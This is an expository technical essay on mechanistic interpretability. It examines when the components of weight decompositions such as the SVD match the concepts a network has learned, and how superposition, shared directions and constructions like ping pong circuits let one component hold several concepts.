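# Superposition of Several Concepts in the Components of Weight Decompositions

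## Weight components and the concepts they carry

A trained neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, large matrices of numbers that turn one list of numbers into the next. Looking at these numbers one at a time reveals very little, so mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, needs a way to divide a network into parts small enough to study. Some researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and treat each simpler matrix as a candidate for one thing the network has learned, such as detecting that the previous word is a negation or that an image has a horizontal stroke near the top.

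The components of a weight decomposition often do not match purposes one to one. A component can serve several unrelated purposes, and a purpose can be spread across several components. The degree of mismatch depends partly on the decomposition method and partly on how the network has packed what it learned into a limited number of dimensions.

### One matrix as a sum of components

Take a layer with weight matrix $W$. It receives an activation vector $x$, the list of numbers that the earlier layers have produced for the current input, and returns $Wx$. The simplest matrices that do anything at all have rank one, which means that each is a product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. Applied to $x$, such a matrix gives $u\,(v^\top x)$: a single number, the product of $x$ with $v$, scales the fixed vector $u$. So $v$ is the reading direction, the input pattern to which the component responds, and $u$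 is the writing direction, the pattern that it adds to the output. Any matrix is a sum of such components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

A 2-by-2 case is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One way to split it is by columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

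The singular value decomposition (SVD), which insists that the reading directions be perpendicular to each other and the writing directions too, gives something else:

$$W = \tfrac{3}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both decompositions are exact. Suppose that the first input coordinate is 1 when the previous word is a negation, and the second is 1 when the text is in French. The column split has one component for each property. In the SVD, when the input is a negation alone, $x = (1,0)$, the first component outputs $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the second outputs $(0.5, -0.5)$, which add up to the correct $(2,1)$. For French alone, they output $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Each SVD component therefore responds to both properties, and their outputs must be added to get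 the correct result for either one.

A split is called overcomplete when it has more components than the matrix has dimensions. For example, the same $W$ is the sum of three components, $(1,1)^\top(1,1)$, $(1,0)^\top(1,0)$ and $(0,1)^\top(0,1)$. Their reading directions cannot all be perpendicular, because at most two directions in a plane can be mutually perpendicular. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) allow overcomplete splits so that their method can find more mechanisms than a matrix has rows or columns.

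$W$ alone does not determine the right way to split it into components. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) calls the choice of basis "somewhat arbitrary", since a linear map has no preferred set of directions, and suggests using the data to help choose one. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues similarly that, for weight decomposition in general, the weights alone do not determine which of the many possible components the network uses. Decomposition methods therefore need a further criterion, and they differ mostly in which one they choose.

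### Concepts, and why they can share dimensions

A concept is a property of inputs that the network has learned to detect or use. Most papers call this a "feature", a term that has proved hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which would exclude an unfamiliar regularity that a network discovered in protein structure. The paper settles on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concedes that this is slightly circular. The difficulty matters in practice because someone has to guess which concepts a language model has learned, whereas the experimenter knows the concepts in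 a toy network from having put them into the data.

In superposition, a network stores or processes more concepts than there are dimensions, along directions that are not perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent each concept along its own direction, with some overlap between directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, a readout along another concept's direction picks up a trace of the first.

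Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often concepts occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two concepts in a single dimension. Each is present ($f=1$) independently with probability $p$, and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout takes the positive part of $h$ as the first concept and the negative part as the second. It is right when neither is present and right when exactly one is. It fails only when both are, since $1-1=0$ looks like an empty input, and that happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each concept's variance that the readout recovers is

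$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the two concepts are both active in one input out of 400, and the readout recovers about 95 per cent of the variance. With $p = 0.5$, it recovers none. The best purely linear readout of $h$ recovers half the variance for every value of $p$, so the arrangement needs a nonlinearity as well as rare concepts. Here the nonlinearity is the step that cuts off the negative part.

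Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, and people easily confuse the two. A neuron or component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between superposition and polysemanticity with two concepts that each sit on their own neuron. Rotating the concept directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is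 lost. The SVD of the 2-by-2 matrix above is similar. Both of its components are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are only two concepts in two dimensions. A polysemantic component therefore doesn't by itself show that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, since the decomposition may have mixed concepts that the network keeps separate.

### What a network represents and what it does

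Researchers more commonly look for concepts in a network's activations than in its weights. In sparse dictionary learning, they collect activation vectors over many inputs and fit a large set of directions to them, so that a sum of only a few directions approximates each vector. This produces a catalogue of the concepts present at some point in the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that it omits how the network forms those concepts and what effect they have afterwards. Other activation-based methods model the step from one layer to the next by fitting simpler functions to it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the mismatch between these functions and the network's actual computation makes it hard to relate the resulting account to the network's weights, or to edit those weights predictably.

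Networks can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently. If a network applies two linear maps, $W_1$ and then $W_2$, replacing them with $MW_1$ and $W_2M^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $M$ leaves every output unchanged. The activations between the maps can still change, and directions that were perpendicular can become oblique. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss and Saxe, 2026) extends this point to nonlinear networks that have more parameters than they need. Changes to the parameters of these networks can add, duplicate or scale features while preserving the function exactly.

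This argument also counts against naive weight decomposition. The matrix $M$ changes the singular vectors of $W_1$ and $W_2$ too, so decomposing one matrix in isolation is no more reliable a guide to the network's function than a picture of its activations. Weight decomposition has a narrower advantage, because its components add up to the matrix the network computes with. Finding out which components matter still requires looking at the inputs the matrix receives and at what the rest of the network does with its output.

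Shi and colleagues relate an argument by Olah and colleagues (2025) against a simple way of combining the two approaches, which is to take one dictionary direction before the matrix and another after it and compute the single number that $W$ gives for the pair. Under superposition, every other concept that overlaps either direction also contributes to this number. For one feature of a one-layer language model, this interference was similar in size to the real connections, so no threshold could separate the two. Olah and colleagues label their own report low-confidence. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has tested weight decomposition on a case where the interference is known, so it is not established that it does better.

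### Orthogonal components and orthogonal concepts

The SVD splits a matrix into components that are orthogonal (perpendicular) to one another. Whether the concepts are also orthogonal depends on the trained network and not on the choice of decomposition, though people often confuse the two claims.

It is also worth being careful about what "orthogonal components" means. Two rank-one components count as perpendicular, when one lays out their entries as long vectors, if

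$$(u_1^\top u_2)(v_1^\top v_2) = 0,$$

and for that it is enough that *either* the reading directions *or* the writing directions are perpendicular. In the column split of the 2-by-2 matrix, the writing directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The two components are still perpendicular as matrices, because they read different coordinates. The SVD demands more, namely perpendicular directions on both sides.

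*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of five mechanisms that SVD cannot recover, although they are orthogonal in weight space. The paper's smallest network maps five inputs through two hidden dimensions, so its weight matrix has two rows and five columns. The natural components are the five columns, each of which reads one input and writes one direction in the hidden plane. They are mutually perpendicular in the ten-dimensional weight space because each reads a different input, but their writing directions overlap heavily because all five lie in the same plane. The matrix has rank two, so the SVD can return at most two components, too few to recover the five mechanisms.

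### When a component is active

To say what a component does, one has to say on which inputs it is active, and the word has two meanings. In the local sense, a component is active when the input has a large product with its reading direction. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this as

$$a_c(x) = \lVert u_c\rVert\, v_c^\top x,$$

where the length of the writing direction makes components comparable. In the causal sense, a component is active when its removal changes the network's output.

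The local and causal senses can disagree. In the 2-by-2 matrix, the second SVD component has a large product with the input $x = (1,-1)$ and writes $(1,-1)$. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two outputs, that contribution is $1-1=0$, and deleting the component changes nothing for this input. The disagreement runs mostly one way, because a component whose product with the input is exactly zero writes nothing, so removing it cannot matter there. But under superposition, an input overlaps slightly with the reading directions of many absent concepts, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect more components to interact with an input than the output depends on. A component may therefore look polysemantic in the local sense and monosemantic in the causal one, which makes a claim about what it "responds to" unclear unless the author states which sense is meant.

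In the causal sense, whether removing a component changes the output can depend on which other components are removed with it. Suppose two components write equal and opposite vectors on some input. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important, because they require that unimportant components be removable in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so they train a second function to predict each component's causal importance on each input, as a number from 0 to 1. This approach comes from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), and its predictions can be wrong because they are learned estimates.

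### Bilinear layers and the interaction matrix

The previous sections covered a single linear map. About two thirds of the parameters in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), layers that put a nonlinear function between two linear maps. An ordinary MLP applies that function to each neuron separately. Sharkey argues that this makes the layer very hard to decompose, because each output depends on all the inputs jointly in a way that does not seem to break up into smaller interactions.

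A bilinear layer avoids the difficulty. It multiplies two linear maps of the same input, element by element:

$$g(x) = (W_1x)\odot(W_2x).$$

Written out for the output with index $a$, this is

$$g(x)_a = \Big(\sum_i W_{1,ai}\,x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j W_{2,aj}\,x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} T_{aij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad T_{aij} = W_{1,ai}W_{2,aj}.$$

The array $T$ is a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs. It describes the layer completely, because every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs and $T$ contains the weights.

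Usually one cares about a particular output direction $o$, for instance the one that raises the score of the digit 5 in an image classifier. Summing the tensor along it gives an ordinary matrix with entries $\sum_a o_a T_{aij}$. Only the symmetric part of that matrix matters, because $x_ix_j$ and $x_jx_i$ are the same number, so one averages the matrix with its transpose. The result is the interaction matrix $Q$, and the output along $o$ is

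$$o^\top g(x) = x^\top Q\,x .$$

If another linear map follows, as in a transformer, one first multiplies it into the tensor. For example, an output that should be large only when two concepts occur together could be the product $x_1x_2$. Its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ in both off-diagonal entries.

The layer is also realistic. In a comparison by Noam Shazeer (2020) that Sharkey cites, bilinear layers did at least as well per parameter as the standard MLPs and slightly worse than the best gated variant, though the models had only about 120 million parameters.

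Since $Q$ is symmetric, it splits into rank-one components $\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top$ with perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, much as the SVD splits an ordinary weight matrix. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) used this split in *Weight-based Decomposition* and warned that one eigenvector may hold several concepts, and that forcing the eigenvectors to be perpendicular may divide one concept among several of them. This raises three questions for both matrices and tensors: whether and when orthogonal components separate a network's concepts, when several concepts end up in the same component, and which methods can recover concepts that share a component.

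## When orthogonal components coincide with concepts

The SVD carries two mathematical guarantees, and neither is about concepts. Written with directions of length one, it is

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors of $W$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of component $i$.

The Eckart–Young theorem (1936) guarantees that no rank-$k$ matrix is closer to $W$ than the sum of $W$'s first $k$ singular components, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The remaining error is $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots$. This measure treats all input directions as equally common, but in a real network some may be more common than others.

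If the nonzero singular values of $W$ all differ, its SVD is also unique apart from signs, and flipping both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the component $u_iv_i^\top$ unchanged. If two nonzero singular values are equal, rotating the two reading directions within their plane and the two writing directions within theirs by the same angle gives another valid SVD of the same matrix.

### Orthogonality as a convention

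It is easy to read too much into uniqueness. Put the writing directions of any exact split of $W$ into the columns of a matrix $A$, and the reading directions into the rows of a matrix $B$, so that $W = AB$. Then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W = AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B),$$

and the columns of $AR$ with the rows of $R^{-1}B$ are another set of components with exactly the same sum. For a matrix of rank 100, $R$ has 10,000 free numbers. A hundred of them only shift length between a reading direction and its writing direction, which leaves 9,900 ways to change the components themselves.

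The SVD picks one of the many exact splits of a weight matrix by requiring both the reading directions and the writing directions to be perpendicular. Requiring this on only one side would not be enough, since any set of perpendicular writing directions that spans the output space gives an exact split. The SVD is therefore unique because of a mathematical constraint. Whether it also describes what the network learned depends on whether the network's concepts happen to be perpendicular on both sides.

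### Two overlapping concepts

Suppose a matrix handles two concepts, negation (N) and French (F), with perpendicular writing directions $u_N$ and $u_F$. Their reading directions $v_N$ and $v_F$ are 60 degrees apart, so $v_N^\top v_F = 0.5$. If both concepts have strength 1,

$$W = u_N v_N^\top + u_F v_F^\top .$$

The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, and the singular writing directions are its eigenvectors. In the basis $(u_N, u_F)$,

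$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The eigenvectors point along $u_N+u_F$ and $u_N-u_F$, and the SVD comes out as

$$W = \tfrac12 (u_N+u_F)(v_N+v_F)^\top + \tfrac12 (u_N-u_F)(v_N-v_F)^\top .$$

Multiplying this out cancels the cross terms. One component is the sum of the two concepts and the other is their difference, so each contains both equally.

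Two equally strong concepts mix as thoroughly when their reading directions are 89 degrees apart as when they are 60 degrees apart. If the cosine between the directions is $c$, the eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, but the eigenvectors are the same for every nonzero $c$. At exactly 90 degrees, the singular values are equal, and the SVD that separates negation from French is one of infinitely many valid ones.

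The 2-by-2 matrix of the previous section is the same case with the sides swapped, since its two columns have equal length and overlap with cosine 0.8. Its singular values, 3 and 1, are far apart, but both components are still half-and-half mixtures of the two concepts. A gap between singular values is therefore no evidence that the components are separate concepts, because overlap between equally strong concepts produces a gap by itself.

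In the 60-degree example, the approximation guarantee even favors a component that mixes the concepts over one that matches a single concept. The squared entries of $W$ add up to 2. Keeping only the negation component leaves an error of 1, while keeping only the sum component leaves an error of 0.5, because the sum component covers part of both concepts.

Unequal strengths change the picture. With strength 3 for negation and 1 for French,

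$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the singular values are 3.05 and 0.85. The top writing direction now has a cosine of 0.98 with $u_N$, an angle of about 10 degrees, and the top reading direction is only 3 degrees from $v_N$. The weaker component fares worse. Its reading direction has to be perpendicular to the top one, which nearly coincides with $v_N$, whereas the true direction for French is 60 degrees from $v_N$. It ends up 33 degrees away from $v_F$. A researcher who inspected only the top component would find an almost perfect negation detector, and might then trust the weaker component more than it deserves.

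For strengths $s_1 > s_2$ and a cosine $c$ between the reading directions, the angle $\theta$ between the top writing direction and that of the stronger concept satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2-s_2^2}.$$

| Ratio of strengths | $\theta$ for $c = 0.1$ | $\theta$ for $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° |
| 1.1 | 23° | 40° |
| 2 | 4° | 17° |
| 3 | 2° | 10° |

Having less overlap between concepts can partly make up for having less difference in their strengths, and vice versa, but the components heavily mix concepts of nearly equal strength even when the concepts are almost perpendicular.

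### Three concepts in a plane

Now put three concepts of strength 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let each write along the direction it reads. For an input of length one in any direction, the squared cosines with the three directions add up to 1.5. It follows that

$$W = v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top + v_3v_3^\top = 1.5\,I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, so every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane gives an equally valid SVD. A computer program will return some pair, and which one it returns is an accident of the algorithm.

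Even if the pair is chosen by hand, two components can't match three concepts one to one. If one component reads along $v_1$, it also responds to the other two concepts, with cosine $-0.5$. The other component reads at a right angle to $v_1$ and responds to concepts 2 and 3 with opposite signs. The first component therefore distinguishes concept 1 from the other two, and the second distinguishes concept 2 from concept 3.

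Two perpendicular concepts of strength 1.5 produce the matrix $1.5\,I$, and so do five concepts of strength 0.6 arranged as a pentagon. No method, including the SVD, can determine from the matrix alone which set of concepts produced it. That would also require the inputs or the rest of the network.

### Conditions for a match

Suppose the network's concepts give $W = \sum_c s_c u_c v_c^\top$, again with directions of length one. If the writing directions are mutually perpendicular and the reading directions are too, this sum is an SVD of $W$. If the strengths also differ, the SVD's components are unique, so they match the concepts exactly. Conversely, singular components are always perpendicular on both sides, so the SVD cannot return all the concepts unless their writing directions and their reading directions are each mutually perpendicular.

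An exact match also limits the number of concepts, since a matrix has no more singular components than it has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. Exactly perpendicular concepts can't exceed this limit, but nearly perpendicular ones can, because a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Real concepts will at best come close to these conditions, and how close is close enough is a question for perturbation theory. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound how far singular vectors turn when a matrix changes. Take an ideal matrix with perpendicular concepts and singular values $\sigma_j$, and let $E$ be the difference between it and the actual matrix. The angle $\theta_j$ between the ideal and the actual reading direction of component $j$ then satisfies

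$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,(2\sigma_1+\lVert E\rVert)\,\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\sigma_{j-1}^2-\sigma_j^2,\ \sigma_j^2-\sigma_{j+1}^2)},$$

where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the most by which $E$ can stretch a vector of length one. The writing directions obey the same bound. The overlaps between concepts enter at the top and the gaps between their strengths at the bottom, as in the two-concept formula.

The bound covers the worst case and is often loose. If the ideal matrix in the example with strengths 3 and 1 has French's reading direction at a right angle to $v_N$, then $\lVert E\rVert$ is about 0.52 and the bound is 0.84, while the actual sines are 0.18 for the writing directions and 0.05 for the reading directions. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) reports that the classical version of the theorem needs a gap about 157 times the size of the perturbation to guarantee an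 error below 0.01.

For concepts of similar strength, the theorem is more useful when applied to a group of singular vectors. Yu and colleagues also state it in this form, where only the gap between the group and the components outside it matters. If five concepts have nearly equal strengths and all others are much weaker, the SVD can recover the five-dimensional space that the five concepts span, but the individual directions it returns inside that space mean little.

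Training may supply some of the orthogonality that the SVD needs. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reports that, in a toy model, the concepts used by an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, became perpendicular to the others. The eigenvectors of interaction matrices must also be orthogonal, and Pearce and colleagues suggest interpreting each one together with those that tend to be active alongside it.

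### Modes of a deep linear network

There is one class of networks in which singular components have a better claim than convention. A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training of such a network exactly. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output lists predicted properties, such as being able to fly:

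$$\hat y = W_2W_1x .$$

The training data enter through the matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$, the average of $yx^\top$ over all examples, which records which properties go with which items. Let its SVD be $\sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$, where each term is a mode. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning rate is small and the initial weights are small and random, then at training time $t$

$$W_2(t)W_1(t) = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

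The directions stay fixed from the start, and only the strengths $a_\alpha$ change. Each rises along an S-shaped curve from a small initial value $\epsilon$ to $s_\alpha$. This takes about $(\tau/s_\alpha)\ln(s_\alpha/\epsilon)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale, so the network learns strong modes before weak ones.

A network with a single weight matrix ends up with the same map, but it learns all modes at roughly the same time. We therefore cannot tell from the trained matrix product $W_2W_1$ that its modes were learned in separate steps. The argument for treating the modes as units comes from the order in which a deep network learns them.

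A small data set from the paper shows what the modes are. It has four items, with one property common to all of them, one for the two animals, one for the two plants, and one unique to each item. The SVD of these data gives four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animal against plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
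| Bird against fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The canary activates three of the four modes, and every mode responds to at least two items, so none of them represents the canary alone. Each mode except the uniform one marks a distinction in the hierarchy, and the mode for the broad distinction is stronger than those for the narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues show that this pattern holds in general for data in which properties pass down a regular tree with occasional random changes.

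The modes also explain a temporary error. Early in training, a deep linear network increasingly predicts that salmon can fly, and later it unlearns this. If the correct value is 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon, the "all items" mode contributes 0.25 to the prediction for the salmon, the animal–plant mode another 0.25, and the bird–fish mode $-0.5$. Until the network has learned the bird–fish mode, it extends the canary's ability to fly to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with one weight matrix never learns and then unlearns an error in this way.

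Even here the SVD is not fully determined. The bird–fish and tree–flower modes have equal strength, so they can be rotated into each other. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one component that is positive for canaries and oaks and negative for salmon and roses, and another that groups canaries with roses. Neither matches a recognizable concept, but both belong to a valid SVD of the same data. The network learns the tied modes at the same speed, so the timing of learning doesn't distinguish the original modes from the rotated ones. Regular hierarchies produce such ties at every level with several branching points, because a mode's strength depends only on its level in the tree. In real data, random irregularities would break the ties, but the components' directions would then depend on those irregularities.

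### Whether a distinction is a concept

If a concept is a property of inputs that the network has learned to detect or use, there is a good case for counting "animal against plant" as one. The network learns this distinction in one step and uses it to generalise. When Saxe and colleagues teach the network a new property of a pine, it extends the property to other items in proportion to how similar their hidden activations are to the pine's. The learned modes determine this similarity.

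But the components match ordinary concepts only loosely. "Is an animal", as a present-or-absent property, has the values $(1,1,0,0)$ on the four items, which is the sum of the "all items" and "animal against plant" modes. The mismatch grows lower in the tree. A component that is positive for birds and negative for fish responds to two properties, since an oak is neither. Whether that makes the component polysemantic depends on how later layers use it. A layer that treats the signed value as one quantity uses the distinction as a unit. If a later nonlinearity instead sends the positive and negative parts to different places, the component serves two concepts.

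The structure of the data matters as much as the definition. Saxe and colleagues also derive the modes for data that don't form a tree. When the items form separate clusters, the modes correspond to cluster membership, which is close to what most people mean by a concept. Disjoint categories share neither items nor properties, so both their item vectors and their property vectors are perpendicular. When the items lie on a ring, as the months of the year do, the modes are waves around the ring, ordered from low to high frequency. A wave that is positive in summer and negative in winter might count as a concept, but it is harder to argue that one that changes sign every two months does.

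Noise adds a further requirement. For a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties, the paper defines the coherence

$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

where SNR measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. At $C \le 1$ the network does not learn the category at all. The threshold is lenient: with an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has $C \approx 1.26$ and passes.

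### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier nonlinear network trained on plants and animals. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The review *Neural networks* (2023) adds that choices that work well for training deep linear networks also work well for highly nonlinear ones. Both observations are about how networks learn, and they make it plausible that strong regularities in the data shape nonlinear networks early on. They do not show that the singular vectors of any particular weight matrix in such a network are its concepts.

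Even in the linear case, the result is about the product $W_2W_1$. A single layer is less predictable, because of the freedom that any two successive linear maps have:

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{A}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{A}\,Q^{-1},$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the modes' writing and reading directions, $A$ holds their strengths, and $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Small initial weights make $Q$ nearly orthogonal. The expression for $W_1$ is then itself an SVD, and decomposing $W_1$ alone reveals the right reading directions, ties aside. Large initial weights give no such assurance, and the singular vectors of $W_1$ may have little to do with the modes.

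The hidden neurons illustrate the same freedom. Each neuron contributes one rank-one component to the product $W_2 W_1$, formed from a column of $W_2$ and a row of $W_1$, and these components sum exactly to the network's map. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, single neurons responded to mixtures of items, and the mixtures differed between trained networks even though the overall map was the same.

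The assumptions also rule out training that starts from substantial prior knowledge, such as further training of an existing model. As the paper notes, a linear network cannot perform computations that depend on context. The modes come from the data, so anyone can find them by computing the SVD of $\Sigma^{yx}$ without training a network. So when a trained network's singular vectors look like sensible categories, it is worth checking whether the correlations in the data would produce the same categories.

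The most serious gap in the proofs is that they cover linear networks, which gain nothing from superposition. If a linear network's hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the optimal solution is to keep the strongest and drop the rest, by the Eckart–Young theorem. A nonlinear network can use superposition instead when concepts are rare. The match between singular components and learned structure is therefore least certain where a network has packed in the most concepts.

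## How one component can hold several concepts

The SVD requires perpendicular components, so each one can be a rotated mixture of several concepts. Dropping that requirement can avoid this mixing, and it allows more components than the matrix has dimensions. But a rank-one component can still hold several concepts, because a sum of rank-one matrices can also have rank one.

### Shared directions

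Suppose two components have the same writing direction $u$, or the same reading direction $v$. Then

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top, \qquad u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1+u_2)\,v^\top .$$

Either way, the sum is a single rank-one component. Vectors that differ only in length or sign count as the same direction here, since the scalar factor can be moved to the other vector in the product.

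The sum of two rank-one matrices $u_1v_1^\top$ and $u_2v_2^\top$ can have rank one only if they share a direction, meaning that $u_1$ is parallel to $u_2$ or $v_1$ is parallel to $v_2$. Suppose neither pair is parallel. Then some input is perpendicular to $v_2$ but not to $v_1$, and the sum maps it to a nonzero multiple of $u_1$. Another input is perpendicular to $v_1$ but not to $v_2$, and the sum maps it to a nonzero multiple of $u_2$. These two outputs lie on different lines, while all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so the sum has rank two.

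Limiting rank therefore does not prevent a component from holding two mechanisms that share a direction. But the earlier weight-decomposition methods relied on rank to keep components simple. Braun and colleagues allowed components of any rank but penalised high rank. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* fixed the rank at one and dropped the simplicity penalty as unnecessary.

Braun and colleagues expected their criteria to produce a "cat" mechanism and a "car" mechanism, and to produce "cat or car" only if the network had machinery for that combination. But suppose cats and cars have perpendicular reading directions of length one and write along the same $u$. On an image with a cat or a car but not both, the network needs one component of rank one, whether the decomposition has merged the two or not. Neither the rank nor the number of needed components favours keeping them apart. (The formula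 that Braun and colleagues actually minimise is a smooth stand-in for rank. It does charge the merged component somewhat more, because its singular value is $\sqrt2$ times as large.)

### Opposite signs

Two concepts can share a reading direction and still respond to different inputs, if one concept gives a large positive product with that direction and the other gives a large negative one.

Suppose a component computes $v^\top x = 3$ when the previous word is a negation and $v^\top x = -3$ when the text is in French. It writes along $u = (1,-1)$ into two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero. A negation gives $(3,-3)$, which becomes $(3,0)$. French gives $(-3,3)$, which becomes $(0,3)$. The same component therefore carries both concepts, and each neuron responds to one of them.

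It is possible to separate them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}v^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}v^\top + \begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}v^\top .$$

On a negation, removing the component on the far right raises the second neuron's input from $-3$ to 0, but the neuron still outputs zero. Removing only part of the component doesn't change the output either. On French text, the other component can be removed without changing the output. Each of the two is monosemantic in the causal sense, although both have a large product with all of these inputs.

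The arrangement fails when both concepts are present, because the products cancel and neither neuron activates. The difference $f_1-f_2$ in the example from Shi and colleagues also fails when both concepts are present. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such two-sided components in a language model, which helped convince them that limiting rank was not enough.

### The ping pong construction

Signs allow only two concepts per reading direction. Many more can share a component if another part of the network determines which of them applies. Alex Gibson's post *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes a hand-built network of this kind, which stores many small circuits and runs exactly one of them on each input. The input contains a number to process and a pair $(i,j)$, which is the address of a circuit.

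In the smallest version, each layer has eight working neurons and a circuit uses one of them at a time, so there are $8\times8=64$ addresses. To run circuit $(3,5)$, the network loads the number $x$ into neuron 3 and leaves the other seven working neurons at zero. Neuron 3 sends $x$, multiplied by a different weight for each target, to all eight working neurons of the next layer. At the same time, the address signal adds a large negative number to every target except neuron 5. A cut-off at zero silences those seven, and neuron 5 outputs the positive part of $w_{35}\,x$. One layer later the roles swap, and neuron 5 sends its value back to neuron 3. The value bounces between the two positions until the circuit has finished. (The full construction also gives each circuit its own bias, which leaves the argument below unchanged for circuits that share a target.)

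The addresses take up extra dimensions. The post's formula gives a total width of 19 for this case, while Bushnaq and colleagues say the 64-circuit version has layers of width 21 but don't say how that width is divided.

Between two layers, the working neurons have $8\times8=64$ weights, one for each circuit. Write $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The component for circuit $(i,j)$ is then $w_{ij}\,e_je_i^\top$. The eight circuits that start at neuron 3 share the reading direction $e_3$, and they add up to

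$$\Big(\sum_j w_{3j}\,e_j\Big)e_3^\top ,$$

which is one column of the weight matrix and has rank one. The eight circuits that end at neuron 5 share a writing direction and add up to a row, which also has rank one, even with the biases included. So eight components can do the work of 64. Each input needs exactly one component in either version, and the merged one is polysemantic across eight circuits.

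The 64 components merge even though the concepts do not overlap. Each component has its own entry in the matrix, so they are all perpendicular to one another as matrices.

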